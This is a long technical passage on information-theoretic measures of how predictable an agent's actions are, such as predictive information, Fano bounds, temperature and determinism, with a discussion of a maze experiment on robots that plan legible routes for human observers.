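Crutchfield and Feldman call E the excess entropy and prove that it equals the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, call the same quantity predictive information, and their argument takes one line. The mutual information between n past actions and m future ones is H(n) + H(m) − H(n+m). For long runs, this is

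(E + rn) + (E + rm) − (E + r(n+m)) = E.

The parts that grow with the length of the run cancel, so they have no bearing on the future.

A record of 100 actions by a slip-free signal follower has an entropy of 47.4 bits, of which 46.9 bits are the rn term and 0.531 bits are predictive information. This is an example of Bialek and colleagues' observation that most of what anyone collects over a long period is of no use for prediction.

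For all five agents in the table, the last action predicts the future as well as the whole past does, so their entropy rate is H(A′|A) and their predictive information is I(A;A′). When the signal follower slips one time in ten, older actions also help with prediction. The whole past then gives about 0.23 bits about the next action, and the predictive information, which covers the whole future, is about 0.28 bits.

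The entropy rate limits how good forecasts can become in the long run. Predictive information, E, is the total value of the record of past actions for forecasting, and Crutchfield and Feldman describe it as the cost of amnesia. An observer who loses the record and has to start again faces a total of E extra bits of uncertainty, spread over the following actions, until their forecasts are as good as they were.

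Predictive information can be infinite even when the entropy rate is zero. The Thue–Morse sequence, for example, starts from a single 1 and grows by repeatedly replacing every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 01. An agent that followed this sequence would act deterministically. But Crutchfield and Feldman show that if an observer uses only the last n actions to predict the next one, the remaining uncertainty falls roughly as 1/n. Because the entropy rate is zero, the predictive information is the sum of these uncertainties over all n, which grows without limit.

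### From uncertainty to errors

An observer may care less about bits than about how often the forecast is wrong. Fano's inequality gives the minimum error rate for a given amount of remaining uncertainty. Let m be the number of possible actions, X whatever the observer knows, and w the share of guesses that turn out wrong. Then

H(A′|X) ≤ h(w) + w log₂(m−1),

where h is again the entropy of a coin with the given probability of heads. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as a pair of questions. To find out what the agent did, first ask whether the guess was right, which settles at most h(w) bits. If it was wrong, m − 1 actions remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(m−1) bits.

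With two actions, the last term is zero. The slip-free signal follower's past actions leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about its next action. This equals h(0.1), so no forecast from past actions can be wrong less than 10% of the time. Guessing that the agent will repeat its last action achieves this minimum. With 20 possible actions and two bits of remaining uncertainty, the minimum error rate is 27%. Textbooks often give a simpler version for equally frequent actions, w ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m, where I is the mutual information between the guess and the action. It gives 23% in the 20-action example. For two actions, it never gives a minimum above zero, and Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full version in that case.

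Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate, but even the best forecaster may not be able to achieve it. Suppose an agent always goes right after going left, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. In the long run, one step in three is certain and the other two are coin tosses, so knowing the previous action leaves an average uncertainty of two thirds of a bit. The minimum error rate is then 17%, but the best forecaster is wrong 33% of the time. The minimum is achievable only when the uncertainty is the same at every step, and here it is all in the coin tosses.

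The remaining uncertainty also sets an upper limit on the best achievable error rate. With two actions, if the best guess has a chance w of being wrong, at least 2w bits of uncertainty remain. Averaged over all situations, the best error rate is therefore at most half the remaining uncertainty. The last example, at 33%, reaches this limit. Two thirds of a bit thus means an error rate between 17% and 33%, and the entropy alone cannot narrow this range. According to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), Kovalevskij was possibly the first to derive an upper bound from entropy, in 1965, and several others did so independently over the next five years.

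*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known use of Fano's inequality on behaviour. Song and colleagues used mobile-phone records to estimate the entropy of people's movements between cell towers, then converted it into an upper limit on the accuracy of any forecast of the next location. They found that this limit could be as high as 93%. The conversion treats all locations except the most likely one as equally probable. Xu and colleagues note that this makes the limit looser when some of the alternatives are much more likely than others.

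The entropy estimate itself is a more serious problem. Song and colleagues used a method from data compression, which measures how soon new stretches of the record appear. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that this method usually overestimates the entropy rate, especially for short records or many locations. Overestimating the entropy makes the ceiling too low, so a good forecaster might beat it. Counting runs in a short log, by contrast, tends to underestimate the entropy. Even a correct ceiling applies only to forecasts made from the same information. For example, an observer who can see the signal will forecast the slip-free signal follower without error.

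### What pairs of actions miss

An agent's behaviour can be predictable even when the mutual information between successive actions is zero. Suppose two fair coin tosses choose an agent's first two actions, and after that it goes right if its last two actions differed and left if they were the same. All four combinations of successive actions are then equally likely, so the mutual information at lag 1 is zero, and the same is true at lag 2. But anyone who knows the rule and has seen two successive actions can predict every later one. The mutual information at lag 3 is one bit, because each action repeats the one three steps earlier.

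Conditional mutual information reveals the pattern sooner. Martius and Olbrich use it to measure what the action k steps back adds for someone who already knows the actions in between. Call this amount cₖ. For the exclusive-or agent, c₁ is zero, c₂ is one bit and the rest are zero. They also show that

E = Σ k cₖ,

which gives 2 × 1 = 2 bits here, the entropy of the two coin tosses that decide everything. The factor k is there because a dependence that spans k steps can straddle the boundary between past and future in k positions.

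Measuring more lags does not always help. Crutchfield and Feldman analyse a source that produces two fair coin tosses, then their exclusive-or, then two new tosses, and so on. If an agent acted this way, any two of its actions would be independent at every lag, although the previous two actions determine one action in three. They compare this source with two others, given here as agents:

| Agent | I(A;A′), lag 1 | Entropy rate | Predictive information | Best long-run error rate |
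|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin, then goes right once, or left and then right | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0.252 | 33% |
| Tosses a coin, then goes left once, or right twice | 0.044 | 0.667 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Two tosses, then their exclusive-or | 0 | 0.667 | 2.25 | 33% |

All three agents are equally hard to forecast in the long run, because each chooses two of every three actions by coin toss. From the top of the table to the bottom, the mutual information between neighbouring actions falls while the predictive information rises. Crutchfield and Feldman give 2 bits of predictive information for the last agent, which appears slightly too low. Its past and future share log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about its position in the three-action cycle and an average of two thirds of a bit about the current tosses, for a total of about 2.25 bits.

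An observer who looked only at pairs would mistake this last agent for a fair coin and guess wrong half the time instead of a third of the time. Crutchfield and Feldman argue that, in general, regularities an observer misses appear as randomness. Looking at longer runs reduces this apparent randomness, but slowly. By the curve they fitted, an observer who uses runs of ten actions still sees about 0.74 bits of uncertainty per action, and may have to count up to 1,024 different runs.

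Practical work often uses only pairs anyway. Zahedi and colleagues trained chains of simulated robots to maximise the mutual information between successive sensor readings. They say this will not come close to the full predictive information, since a robot's next reading generally depends on more than its present one. They use it because nobody can sample a robot's whole past and future, and because it had worked in earlier experiments.

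### Where the shared information comes from

Mutual information is symmetric, so a positive value between two actions does not show whether one affected the other or both depend on a common cause, such as a state that persists. A signal follower's action has no effect on its next one, but both depend on the signal's colour, which tends to last. In the hallway with two doors, the first action determines which room the agent enters, and the room determines the second action.

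An agent's memory can also create mutual information between its actions. A patrol robot that alternates between two doors in an unchanging corridor must remember which door comes next. In the general model that Zahedi and colleagues describe, an action changes the world, the sensors register the world, the sensor reading updates the memory, and the next action depends on the memory. They removed the memory for their experiments, so apart from gradual changes in the policy as the robots learned, one sensor reading could affect the next only through the robots' bodies and surroundings.

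The third cause, the observer's ignorance of the policy, accounts for the 0.320 bits in the log that pooled a mostly-left half with a mostly-right one. An observer who already knew which policy the agent was following would have gained nothing from its past actions. Bialek and colleagues show that when the unknown parameters are continuous, predictive information keeps growing with the logarithm of the record's length as the observer learns them.

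### When past actions add nothing

Without these three causes, past actions cannot improve a forecast. To prove this, let S′ be the state when the agent chooses its next action A′, and let B be everything that happened before, including all earlier actions. Assume that the observer sees S′ and knows the policy π. Assume also that the policy has no memory, so that it gives the probability of each action from the visible state alone, as Still and Precup define a policy. Any random draw must be fresh at each step, because a stored random number would count as memory. Then for every action a′, state s′ and past b,

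P(a′ | s′, b) = π(a′ | s′).

The past does not appear on the right-hand side. The uncertainty about A′ is therefore the same with or without it, H(A′|S′,B) = H(A′|S′), and the difference between the two is the conditional mutual information:

I(A′;B | S′) = 0.

In Scarlett and Cevher's terms, the past, the state and the next action form a Markov chain, because the action depends on the past only through the state. The data processing inequality then implies that past actions give no more information about the next action than the state does. For the signal follower that errs one time in ten, the colour gives 0.531 bits of information about its next action, while the entire record of past actions gives about 0.23 bits.

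The proof fails if any of its assumptions is false. In the earlier example, half the time the agent repeats its last action without checking the signal. An observer who sees the present colour but not the agent's memory has 0.414 bits of uncertainty about the next action. Knowing the last action reduces this to 0.167 bits, so the past adds 0.247 bits of information. The past can also help when an agent always follows the signal, if the observer does not know which action goes with which colour and considers both pairings equally likely. Seeing one past action together with its colour then reduces the observer's uncertainty about the next action by one bit.

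When the assumptions hold, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the policy's random choices, and it can be large. Past flips don't improve a forecast of a fair coin, for example, and the forecast is still wrong half the time. If past actions improve the forecasts of an observer who believes the assumptions hold, and the improvement is greater than chance would explain, then the agent has memory, part of the state is hidden, or the observer is wrong about the policy.

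## Why deterministic policies are usually easier to predict

An observer who sees the state and knows the policy is uncertain only about the policy's random choices, so they can predict a deterministic agent's actions perfectly. Most observers have a harder task. Some want to forecast where the agent will end up rather than which action it will take, and others know only its past actions. Determinism usually helps them too, but the arguments for this depend on conditions that ordinary agents can violate.

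### Mixing actions makes the next state less certain

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The green button lights a lamp nine times in ten, and the grey button lights it one time in ten. If the agent always presses the same button, an observer who knows which one has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. If the agent chooses between the buttons by tossing a coin, the lamp lights half the time and the observer has one bit of uncertainty.

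This holds for any state s and any policy π. Write H(S′|s) for the uncertainty about the next state, and H(S′|s,a) for what would remain if the observer also knew the action. Then

H(S′|s) − Σ π(a|s) H(S′|s,a) = I(A;S′|s) ≥ 0.

The sum is the average uncertainty left by the pure choices. Mixing them can't reduce the uncertainty below that average, because entropy is concave. The difference between the mixture's uncertainty and the average is the mutual information between the action and the next state, which is 0.531 bits for the lamp.

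Mixing actions can still leave less uncertainty than a badly chosen pure action. If the green button always lit the lamp and the grey one lit it half the time, an agent that always pressed grey would leave one bit of uncertainty about the lamp. An agent that chose between the buttons by coin toss would light the lamp three times in four and leave 0.811 bits. Always pressing green would leave none. For any mixture, at least one of its pure actions leaves no more uncertainty.

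Choosing the most predictable action at each step may not make the whole run as predictable as possible, because an action with a certain outcome can lead to a state where every action's outcome is uncertain. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to the long run. It assumes a finite Markov decision process in which the agent, under any fixed policy, can get from every state to every other and never falls into a fixed cycle. Under these assumptions, it proves that some deterministic policy achieves the lowest possible entropy rate for the sequence of states.

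Their proof replaces the uncertainty at each step with the average that the pure actions would leave. This substitute depends only on the state and the action, so it can serve as an ordinary cost, and a standard theorem says that some deterministic policy π* minimises its long-run average. Write r(π) for the true entropy rate under a policy π and r̃(π) for the rate computed with the substitute. By concavity r̃ is never higher than r, and for a deterministic policy the two are equal. For any other policy π, therefore,

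r(π*) = r̃(π*) ≤ r̃(π) ≤ r(π).

The theorem guarantees that at least one deterministic policy is as predictable as any policy can be. Other deterministic policies can still be hard to predict, because the environment is still noisy and some policies encounter more of that noise than others. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the result to train agents that give up some reward to avoid such noise.

### Slips blur the record

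An observer who sees only actions needs a different argument. Write U and U′ for the actions the agent intends at two times, and A and A′ for the ones it takes. If slips occur independently of everything else and do not affect the state, then A depends on the rest of the history only through U, and A′ only through U′. The actual actions are a noisy copy of the intended ones. Applying the data processing inequality once at each end gives

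I(A;A′) ≤ I(U;A′) ≤ I(U;U′).

For the signal follower at lag 1, the mutual information between intended actions is 0.531 bits. If slips affect one of the two actions one time in ten, it falls to 0.320 bits, and if they affect both at that rate, it falls to 0.198. The agent still uses both actions equally often, so uncertainty about the next action rises by as much as the mutual information falls. With slips in both actions, an observer who knows only the last action will mispredict the next one at least 24% of the time, compared with 10% for the agent that never slips.

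The inequality alone is consistent with no loss of information, but slips like these always destroy some. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) collects results that quantify the loss, and its running example is a channel that flips symbols at random, as the slips do. With two actions and a slip rate of ε, the slips at each end leave at most (1−2ε)² of the information. For ε = 0.1 that is 64% at each end, so at most 0.218 bits remain after both, which is close to the true value of 0.198.

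A rougher limit works for any number of actions. It uses Dobrushin's coefficient, which is the largest difference that changing the intention can make to the probability of any set of actual actions. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) notes that this coefficient is never smaller than the exact factor. If an agent ignores its intention one time in ten and instead picks uniformly at random from all its actions, the coefficient is 0.9, so at most 81% (0.9²) of the mutual information between its intended actions can remain in its actual ones.

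Both conditions on the slips matter. In the hallway with two doors, if an agent always means to take the left door and never slips, the mutual information between its choice of door and its push of the lever is zero. If it slips and goes through the right door one time in ten, then pushes the lever the correct way for that room, the mutual information is 0.469 bits, because the slip changes the state and the state affects the next action.

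Errors that persist can also raise the mutual information. This happens with the signal follower that half the time repeats its last action without checking the signal. Although chance decides when it checks, forecasts from its last action are wrong one time in twelve, compared with one in ten for an agent that always checks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The slip argument compares an agent with a noisier version of itself, so it does not rank different policies. For example, the slip-free signal follower and the agent that always goes left are both deterministic, but the follower has more mutual information between its actions (0.531 bits against zero) and is harder to forecast.

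Randomness can raise the mutual information to its maximum. Suppose an agent tosses a coin on its first day to choose a side, and takes that side from then on. Any two of its actions share one bit, at every lag, because each reveals the result of the toss. The toss makes only the first action uncertain. After seeing that action, an observer can forecast this agent as well as one that always goes left.

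An agent can vary its actions and still have high mutual information. In *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to increase the total correlation across whole sequences of states and actions. Total correlation extends mutual information to many variables. The robots settled into regular cycles of movement, and a trained model forecast their actions more accurately than those of robots trained with the other methods tested.

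A deterministic policy also passes on any variety in its surroundings. If the signal changed colour half the time instead of one time in ten, the slip-free follower's policy would be just as deterministic, but its actions would look exactly like coin tosses to anyone who could not see the signal.

Noise can make an agent easier to forecast if it favours one action. Suppose a fault sends the signal follower left nine times in ten, whatever the signal's colour, and otherwise lets it follow the signal. The agent then goes right only one time in twenty, so an observer who always guesses left is wrong 5% of the time, half the error rate without the fault. The mutual information at lag 1 nevertheless falls from 0.531 bits to about 0.001, as the data processing inequality requires. For an observer who can see the signal, the fault makes the agent harder to predict, raising the error rate from zero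 to 5%.

### Lowering the temperature

Many agents have an adjustable amount of randomness. They estimate a value Q(s,a) for each action and choose by the softmax rule,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b and τ is the temperature. Language models commonly pick their words in the same way. At a high temperature all actions are about equally likely, and as the temperature approaches zero the agent always takes the action with the highest value, unless there is a tie.

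Lowering the temperature makes the action in any given state more predictable, but the mutual information between actions can rise and then fall. The table shows this for the hallway example, with an agent that values the left door at 0.1 more than the right one, and the correct push of the lever at 1 more than the wrong one. The last column is the uncertainty about the door and the push together, for an observer who knows the policy.

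| Temperature | Takes left door | Pushes correctly | Mutual information (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 0.160 | 1.838 |
| 0.3 | 58.3% | 96.6% | 0.767 | 1.196 |
| 0.15 | 66.1% | 99.9% | 0.910 | 0.938 |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 100% | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 100% | 0.058 | 0.058 |

At a temperature of 10, both actions are nearly random and almost independent of each other. As the temperature falls, the strong preference takes effect first. The agent pushes the lever correctly while its choice of door is still nearly random, so an observer can learn a great deal about the push from seeing the door. Further cooling makes the choice of door predictable too, so seeing it gives the observer less and less new information about the push.

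Total uncertainty falls with each row of the table, so the agent becomes easier to predict, while the mutual information first rises and then falls. Someone who tracked only the mutual information would think that lowering the temperature from 0.15 to 0.02 had made the agent less predictable. Total uncertainty might not fall steadily for every agent, because an agent at a lower temperature may also visit different states, and its best actions may be nearly tied in some of them.

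### Planning to be predictable

In *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested how determinism affects people's predictions. Participants predicted each move of a robot in a maze. They could see the robot and its goal, so any uncertainty came from the robot's choices and from what they did not know about its policy.

One of the robots used a model of the observer to plan a route that was easy to predict. The modelled observer knows the maze and the goal, and expects the robot to choose at random among the moves that lie on a shortest path. It predicts one of those moves, picking at random if there is more than one. In the general theory, the observer expects a softmax policy, but the experiments used this simpler rule, which has no temperature parameter.

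At each step, the planner gives the robot a penalty equal to the probability that the observer's prediction is wrong. A step along a corridor has a penalty of zero. Where two moves tie for the shortest path, either has a penalty of one half, and a move that lies on no shortest path has a penalty of one. A route's total penalty is the number of wrong predictions the model observer is expected to make along it. Since the prediction depends only on the robot's current cell, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Lepers and colleagues solve it by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's expected future penalty until the values settle.

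An earlier method, in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), works with whole sequences instead of single steps. A robot with several targets to visit may choose an inefficient first target to make the order of the rest clear. In a web experiment, people saw the robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the remaining sequence. Lepers and colleagues point out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and that predicting whole sequences works poorly in a random environment.

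Suppose a robot enters a room at one corner and must make four moves right and four moves down, in any order, to reach the exit at the opposite corner. There are 70 shortest paths. If the robot breaks every tie at random, the model observer makes 2.9 errors on average. If it goes straight right to the far wall and then follows the wall down, the average falls to 2.0, because only the first four moves are uncertain. A robot using the step-by-step planner therefore heads for the nearest wall that leads to the exit. If a corridor bypasses the room, the robot may take it to avoid the ambiguous moves inside, even if the walk is longer and the observer is sure to make one error at the entrance.

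The same method can make the robot's next position predictable instead of its next action. In one simulated maze, two corridors take the same time on average, but one has slippery cells where, half the time, the robot moves two cells instead of one. A planner for predictable actions rates both corridors equally, since the correct action is equally obvious in both, while a planner for predictable positions takes the corridor without slippery cells.

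Planning only for predictable positions can keep a robot from ever reaching its goal. Lepers and colleagues give the example of a robot with two actions. One reaches the goal one time in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, and the other never moves it. The observer expects the robot to try for the goal, but predicts each time that it will stay put because that is the more likely result. Trying until it succeeds therefore produces one wrong prediction, while never trying produces none, so the planner always chooses the action that never moves the robot. Planning for predictable actions avoids this problem because the observer expects the robot to try, and would wrongly predict its action every time it didn't.

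That protection depends on the observer seeing everything. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) simulated a robot whose observer sees only a few cells. When the robot planned only for predictable actions, it could push downwards forever in a hidden spot while the observer, mistaken about where it was, kept correctly predicting "down". Adding a small penalty for every move solved this problem. The robot then passed through a visible cell early on, which resolved the observer's uncertainty about its route, even though it still had to cross an open room.

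### Forecasts by people

Twenty people took part in the 2024 experiment, but the analysis excludes one because they responded far more slowly than the rest. At each step, participants pressed an arrow key to predict the robot's next move. The robot then followed its policy, regardless of the prediction. Everyone saw three robots, each in the same seven mazes, and the order of the robots varied.

When several moves tied for best, the random robot chose among them at random each time. The fixed-order robot broke ties with a list of preferences, such as right before down. The experimenters picked this list at random from four candidates before each maze, and the robot used it until it reached the goal. The planned robot used the method described above. Results for M6, the largest maze, which has many small rooms, appear separately because they differ so much from the others. Errors are averages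 per participant.

| | Random | Fixed order | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, all mazes | 189 | 189 | 192 |
| Errors expected by the model | 28.5 | 24.0 | 13.8 |
| Errors people made | 30.5 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Errors people made in M6 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Response time per step, all mazes (ms) | 499 | 400 | 335 |
| Response time per step, M6 (ms) | 482 | 437 | 310 |

The published averages for the individual mazes add up to 32.1, 17.2 and 10.3 errors, about 5% more than the published totals. Dividing the totals by 20 participants instead of 19 would explain the discrepancy, which does not affect the ranking.

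Comparing the random and fixed-order robots is the fairest test of determinism, because both always take a shortest path and differ only in how they break ties. The fixed order cut people's errors almost in half. The model predicted a much smaller drop, from 28.5 to 24.0, because its observer never learns and keeps expecting a random pick at every tie.

People do learn, and Lepers and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to this learning. The fixed-order robot is like the agent that tosses a coin once and then keeps to the result. Its early moves show which order it is using, which helps people predict its later ones. How the random robot breaks one tie gives no information about how it will break the next. Since the order could change from one maze to the next, participants had to learn it within a few moves each time.

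Participants tended to make mistakes when the planned robot changed direction, which suggests that they expected it to keep going straight. This expectation may also have helped them. A robot that prefers right to down will cross a room in two straight lines, so they would do well without learning the order. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Lepers and colleagues suggest that a better model of the observer would include both the robot's biases and the direction it is facing.

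The fixed order helped little in M6. People made 10.1 errors, close to the 10.3 calculated from the model for an observer who learns nothing. The experimenters had designed this maze to make the robot's bias less useful, and people found the bias harder to learn among its many small rooms. The planned robot avoided most of the ambiguous moves by taking a route only two steps longer, and people made 2.3 errors with it.

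The planned robot's overall advantage comes entirely from M6. In the other six mazes together, people made about 7 errors with the fixed-order robot and 8 with the planned one, compared with 19 for the random robot. Lepers and colleagues find no significant difference between the fixed-order and planned robots in the simpler mazes. For simple tasks, the evidence favours any consistent habit over random choice. The evidence for planning comes from 19 people and one complex maze.

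In two of the simpler mazes, M3 and M5, the robot that planned to be predictable had two routes with the same expected number of errors, so it chose between them at random. People made more errors with this robot than with the fixed-order robot in both mazes (1.7 against 1.0 in M3, and 1.4 against 0.6 in M5).

Response times followed a similar pattern. People were slowest in open rooms and fastest in corridors, where many pressed the key within 150 milliseconds, too soon to have reacted to the robot's latest move. They had evidently planned several forecasts ahead. As a result, after an unexpected move they often got the next one wrong too and took longer over the following few. With the planned robot, most of these surprises came near the start, when it turned away from the obvious route.

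The participants nevertheless found the planned robot the easiest to anticipate, with an average rating of 5.35 out of 7, compared with 4.85 for the fixed-order robot and 3.75 for the random one. They rated the fixed-order robot slightly more logical than the planned one, perhaps because it always took a shortest path.

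## What the observer knows and can compute

In the maze experiment, people probably forecast the fixed-order robot well because its early moves revealed its habit. An observer who does not know an agent's policy can learn about it by watching, and usually learns a deterministic policy sooner than a random one. But what they learn in one state may not help in another, and working out some deterministic policies would take more computing power than any real observer has.

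### Two possible agents

Suppose an observer is watching one of two agents and considers them equally likely. One prefers left and the other prefers right, and each slips (takes the action it doesn't prefer) with probability ε, independently at every step. If the observer knew which agent it was watching, past actions would not help predict later ones, because the slips are independent. Since the observer doesn't know, each action is evidence about which agent it is, and so about what it will do later.

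Two actions differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2ε(1−ε). Left and right are equally likely overall, so

I(A;A′) = 1 − h(2ε(1−ε)),

where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. The formula holds at every lag. It gives one bit for ε = 0, 0.320 bits for ε = 0.1 and 0.046 bits for ε = 0.25. Here determinism does raise the mutual information, because each action of a more reliable agent reveals more about which agent it is.

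With more past actions, the observer can use Bayes' rule. Each left action multiplies the odds that the agent prefers left by (1−ε)/ε, and each right action divides them by the same factor, which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 3 for ε = 0.25. The table gives the information, in bits, that the past actions provide about the next one.

| Past actions seen | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.320 | 0.046 |
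| 2 | 1 | 0.411 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.530 | 0.164 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.531 | 0.189 |

Slips make past actions weaker evidence of the agent's identity, and they make the next action uncertain even to an observer who knows the identity. A longer record makes up for the weaker evidence but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from future slips. In the limit of a long record, the observer is sure which agent it is but still guesses the next action wrong with probability ε, so the values approach 1 − h(ε).

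The predictive information, which covers the whole future, is one bit at every slip rate below one half, because the past and the future share only the agent's identity and a long enough record reveals it. An observer who doesn't know the identity is more uncertain about the agent's actions, and slips spread this extra uncertainty over more of them. For ε = 0.25, the extra uncertainty is 0.189 bits for the first action, 0.143 for the second and 0.115 for the third, and it eventually totals one bit. For ε = 0, the first action reveals the identity and accounts for the whole bit.

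### A separate rule for every state

Most agents face more than one situation. Suppose there are n states, with m actions available in each, and the observer considers all mⁿ deterministic policies equally likely. The policy's entropy is then n log₂ m bits, which is how much the observer must learn to know the policy completely. For 10 states and 4 actions, there are 1,048,576 policies and the entropy is 20 bits.

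Each state provides two of those bits the first time the observer sees the agent act in it. Later visits provide none, because the agent is deterministic and repeats its action. The action in one state gives no information about the action in another, since the full list of policies contains every combination of actions exactly once. After seeing nine of the ten states, the observer can predict the agent's action perfectly in those nine, but its guess for the tenth will be wrong three times in four.

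How much the observer gains from repetition depends on how often states recur. If each of the ten states is equally likely at every step, the chance that the next state is new after t steps is 0.9ᵗ, and the error rate is 0.75 × 0.9ᵗ. That is 26% after 10 steps and 9% after 20. With a million states, the error rate after 1,000 steps is still 74.9%, because the next state is almost always new. An observer who checked forecasts only in states the agent had already visited would find no errors in either case.

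### Agents that maximise a reward

An agent with a goal is not always easier to generalise about, even though the same goal lies behind its action in every state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair prove a theorem in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that shows when the goal doesn't help. To measure the world model an agent needs, they calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment, which is again n log₂ m bits.

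The theorem covers agents that see the full state and follow a deterministic policy without memory. The reward depends only on the state, and at least two states must have different rewards. The agent may maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its discounted total over infinitely many steps, or its long-run average. If the fixed number of steps is one, the agent must have some chance of starting in each state. The observer knows nothing about the environment at first, so all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely.

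To prove it, we take any two policies and an environment in which the first is optimal, then swap the effects of their actions in every state where they choose differently. The second policy now produces the same behaviour that the first did before the swap, so it is optimal in the altered environment. Swapping does not change the volume of any set of environments, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments.

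Two policies tie with probability zero, because the difference between their total rewards is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing an environment in which one policy does better. The policies therefore divide the environments into mⁿ equal parts, and learning which part contains the true environment gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

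The environment determines the optimal policy, so the mutual information between them is the entropy of the policy. That entropy can be n log₂ m bits only if all mⁿ policies are equally likely. In that case, the agent's actions in different states are independent, as they were for an arbitrary deterministic policy. An observer who knows the reward, knows that the agent is optimal, and has watched it in nine states out of ten can then only guess its action in the tenth.

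Watching what the actions lead to in the other nine states doesn't help either, because the swap in the proof can exchange two actions in the tenth state alone. That changes which action is best there without changing anything the observer has seen.

The result depends on the assumption that the names of the actions mean nothing to the observer in advance. Harwood and colleagues show that it holds for any initial beliefs that relabelling the actions would not change, and that n log₂ m bits is the most a policy can reveal under any beliefs. Real observers usually start with stronger beliefs. They expect "left" to move a robot left in every part of a building, so seeing it go left in one place changes their forecast for the next. An observer who knows both the environment and the reward can calculate the optimal policy and has nothing left to learn. The theorem is best read as describing the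 worst case for an observer of an optimal agent. It does not cover policies that are random, nearly optimal or dependent on memory, which Harwood and colleagues leave for later work, or goals that call for a particular sequence of actions.

### A short list of goals

Suppose instead that the observer knows the environment and that the agent has one of eight equally likely goals, each with a single optimal policy. The observer has at most 3 bits to learn instead of 20. An action that rules out half the goals changes the forecasts in every state where the optimal actions for the remaining goals differ from those for the rejected ones, including states the agent has never visited. People do something similar when they infer someone's goal from their movements.

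A simple voting rule shows how much any such shared structure is worth. The observer gives each possible policy π a starting weight P(π), with the weights adding up to one. At each step, they forecast the action with the most weight behind it, then discard every policy that would have acted differently from the agent. If the forecast is wrong, the actual action had at most half of the remaining weight, so the total at least halves. It can never fall below the weight of the true policy. The number of errors is therefore at most

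log₂ [1/P(π)],

however long the agent runs and whatever order it visits the states in. With eight equally likely goals, the observer makes at most three errors in total.

The guarantee holds only if the true policy is on the list. If the agent's goal is not among the eight candidates, the observer may discard all of them, or may keep one that matches the agent's behaviour so far but predicts the wrong action in a new state. Several goals may also lead to the same actions in every state the agent has visited, so an observer who makes no errors may still not know what the agent will do in a state where those goals lead to different actions.

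### When the policy is random

A random policy is never fully learned, because its probabilities can take any value and the observer can always estimate them more precisely. Bialek and colleagues calculate how much such learning contributes to prediction. If K unknown numbers, fixed at the start, govern the data, then the predictive information after N observations is

(K/2) log₂ N

bits, plus terms that do not grow. This happens because N observations locate each number to within about 1/√N. That narrows the range of possible values by a factor of √N, which is worth ½ log₂ N bits per number.

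Suppose an agent goes left with a fixed probability, and the observer considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The predictive information is 0.28 bits after one action, 1.23 after 10, 2.74 after 100 and 4.38 after 1,000. As the record grows, the gain from each tenfold increase in its length approaches 1.66 bits.

For 10 states and 4 actions, a random policy has 30 unknown probabilities, three per state. Once the observer has seen every state many times, each tenfold increase in the length of the record adds about 50 bits of predictive information. For the deterministic policies, predictive information stops growing at 20 bits. The random agent's behaviour eventually has far more predictive information, although it is harder to forecast. More data keeps improving the observer's estimates, but the improvements soon become tiny. By the same formula, not knowing the 30 probabilities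 adds only about 0.002 bits to the uncertainty of each action after 10,000 steps, while the agent's own randomness does not shrink.

Bialek and colleagues use three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, to illustrate how predictive information can grow with the length of the record. In the first chain, neighbouring spins affect each other with a fixed strength, and the predictive information levels off. In the second, the strength changes at random every 400,000 spins, so an observer has to learn the current value, and the predictive information grows with the logarithm of the record's length. In the third, distant spins also affect each other, with strengths that change in the same way. An observer can detect ever weaker effects in a longer record, and the predictive information grows as a power of its length. An agent whose action varies smoothly with a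 continuous state could also show this power-law growth, since no finite list of numbers describes its policy.

The formula assumes that an observer who knew the K parameters would find no long-range dependence in the data. Such dependence can add another logarithmic term to the predictive information. An observer then cannot use predictive information to tell an agent with unknown parameters from one whose actions depend on the distant past.

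### Pseudorandom agents

So far we have assumed that the observer can carry out any calculation. This assumption matters little when there are only ten states, but it matters a lot when the agent takes its actions from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. The agent goes left for a 0 and right for a 1. Its memory, which is part of its state, contains the seed and the number of steps so far, so its policy is deterministic. Anyone who has the program and the seed can predict every action.

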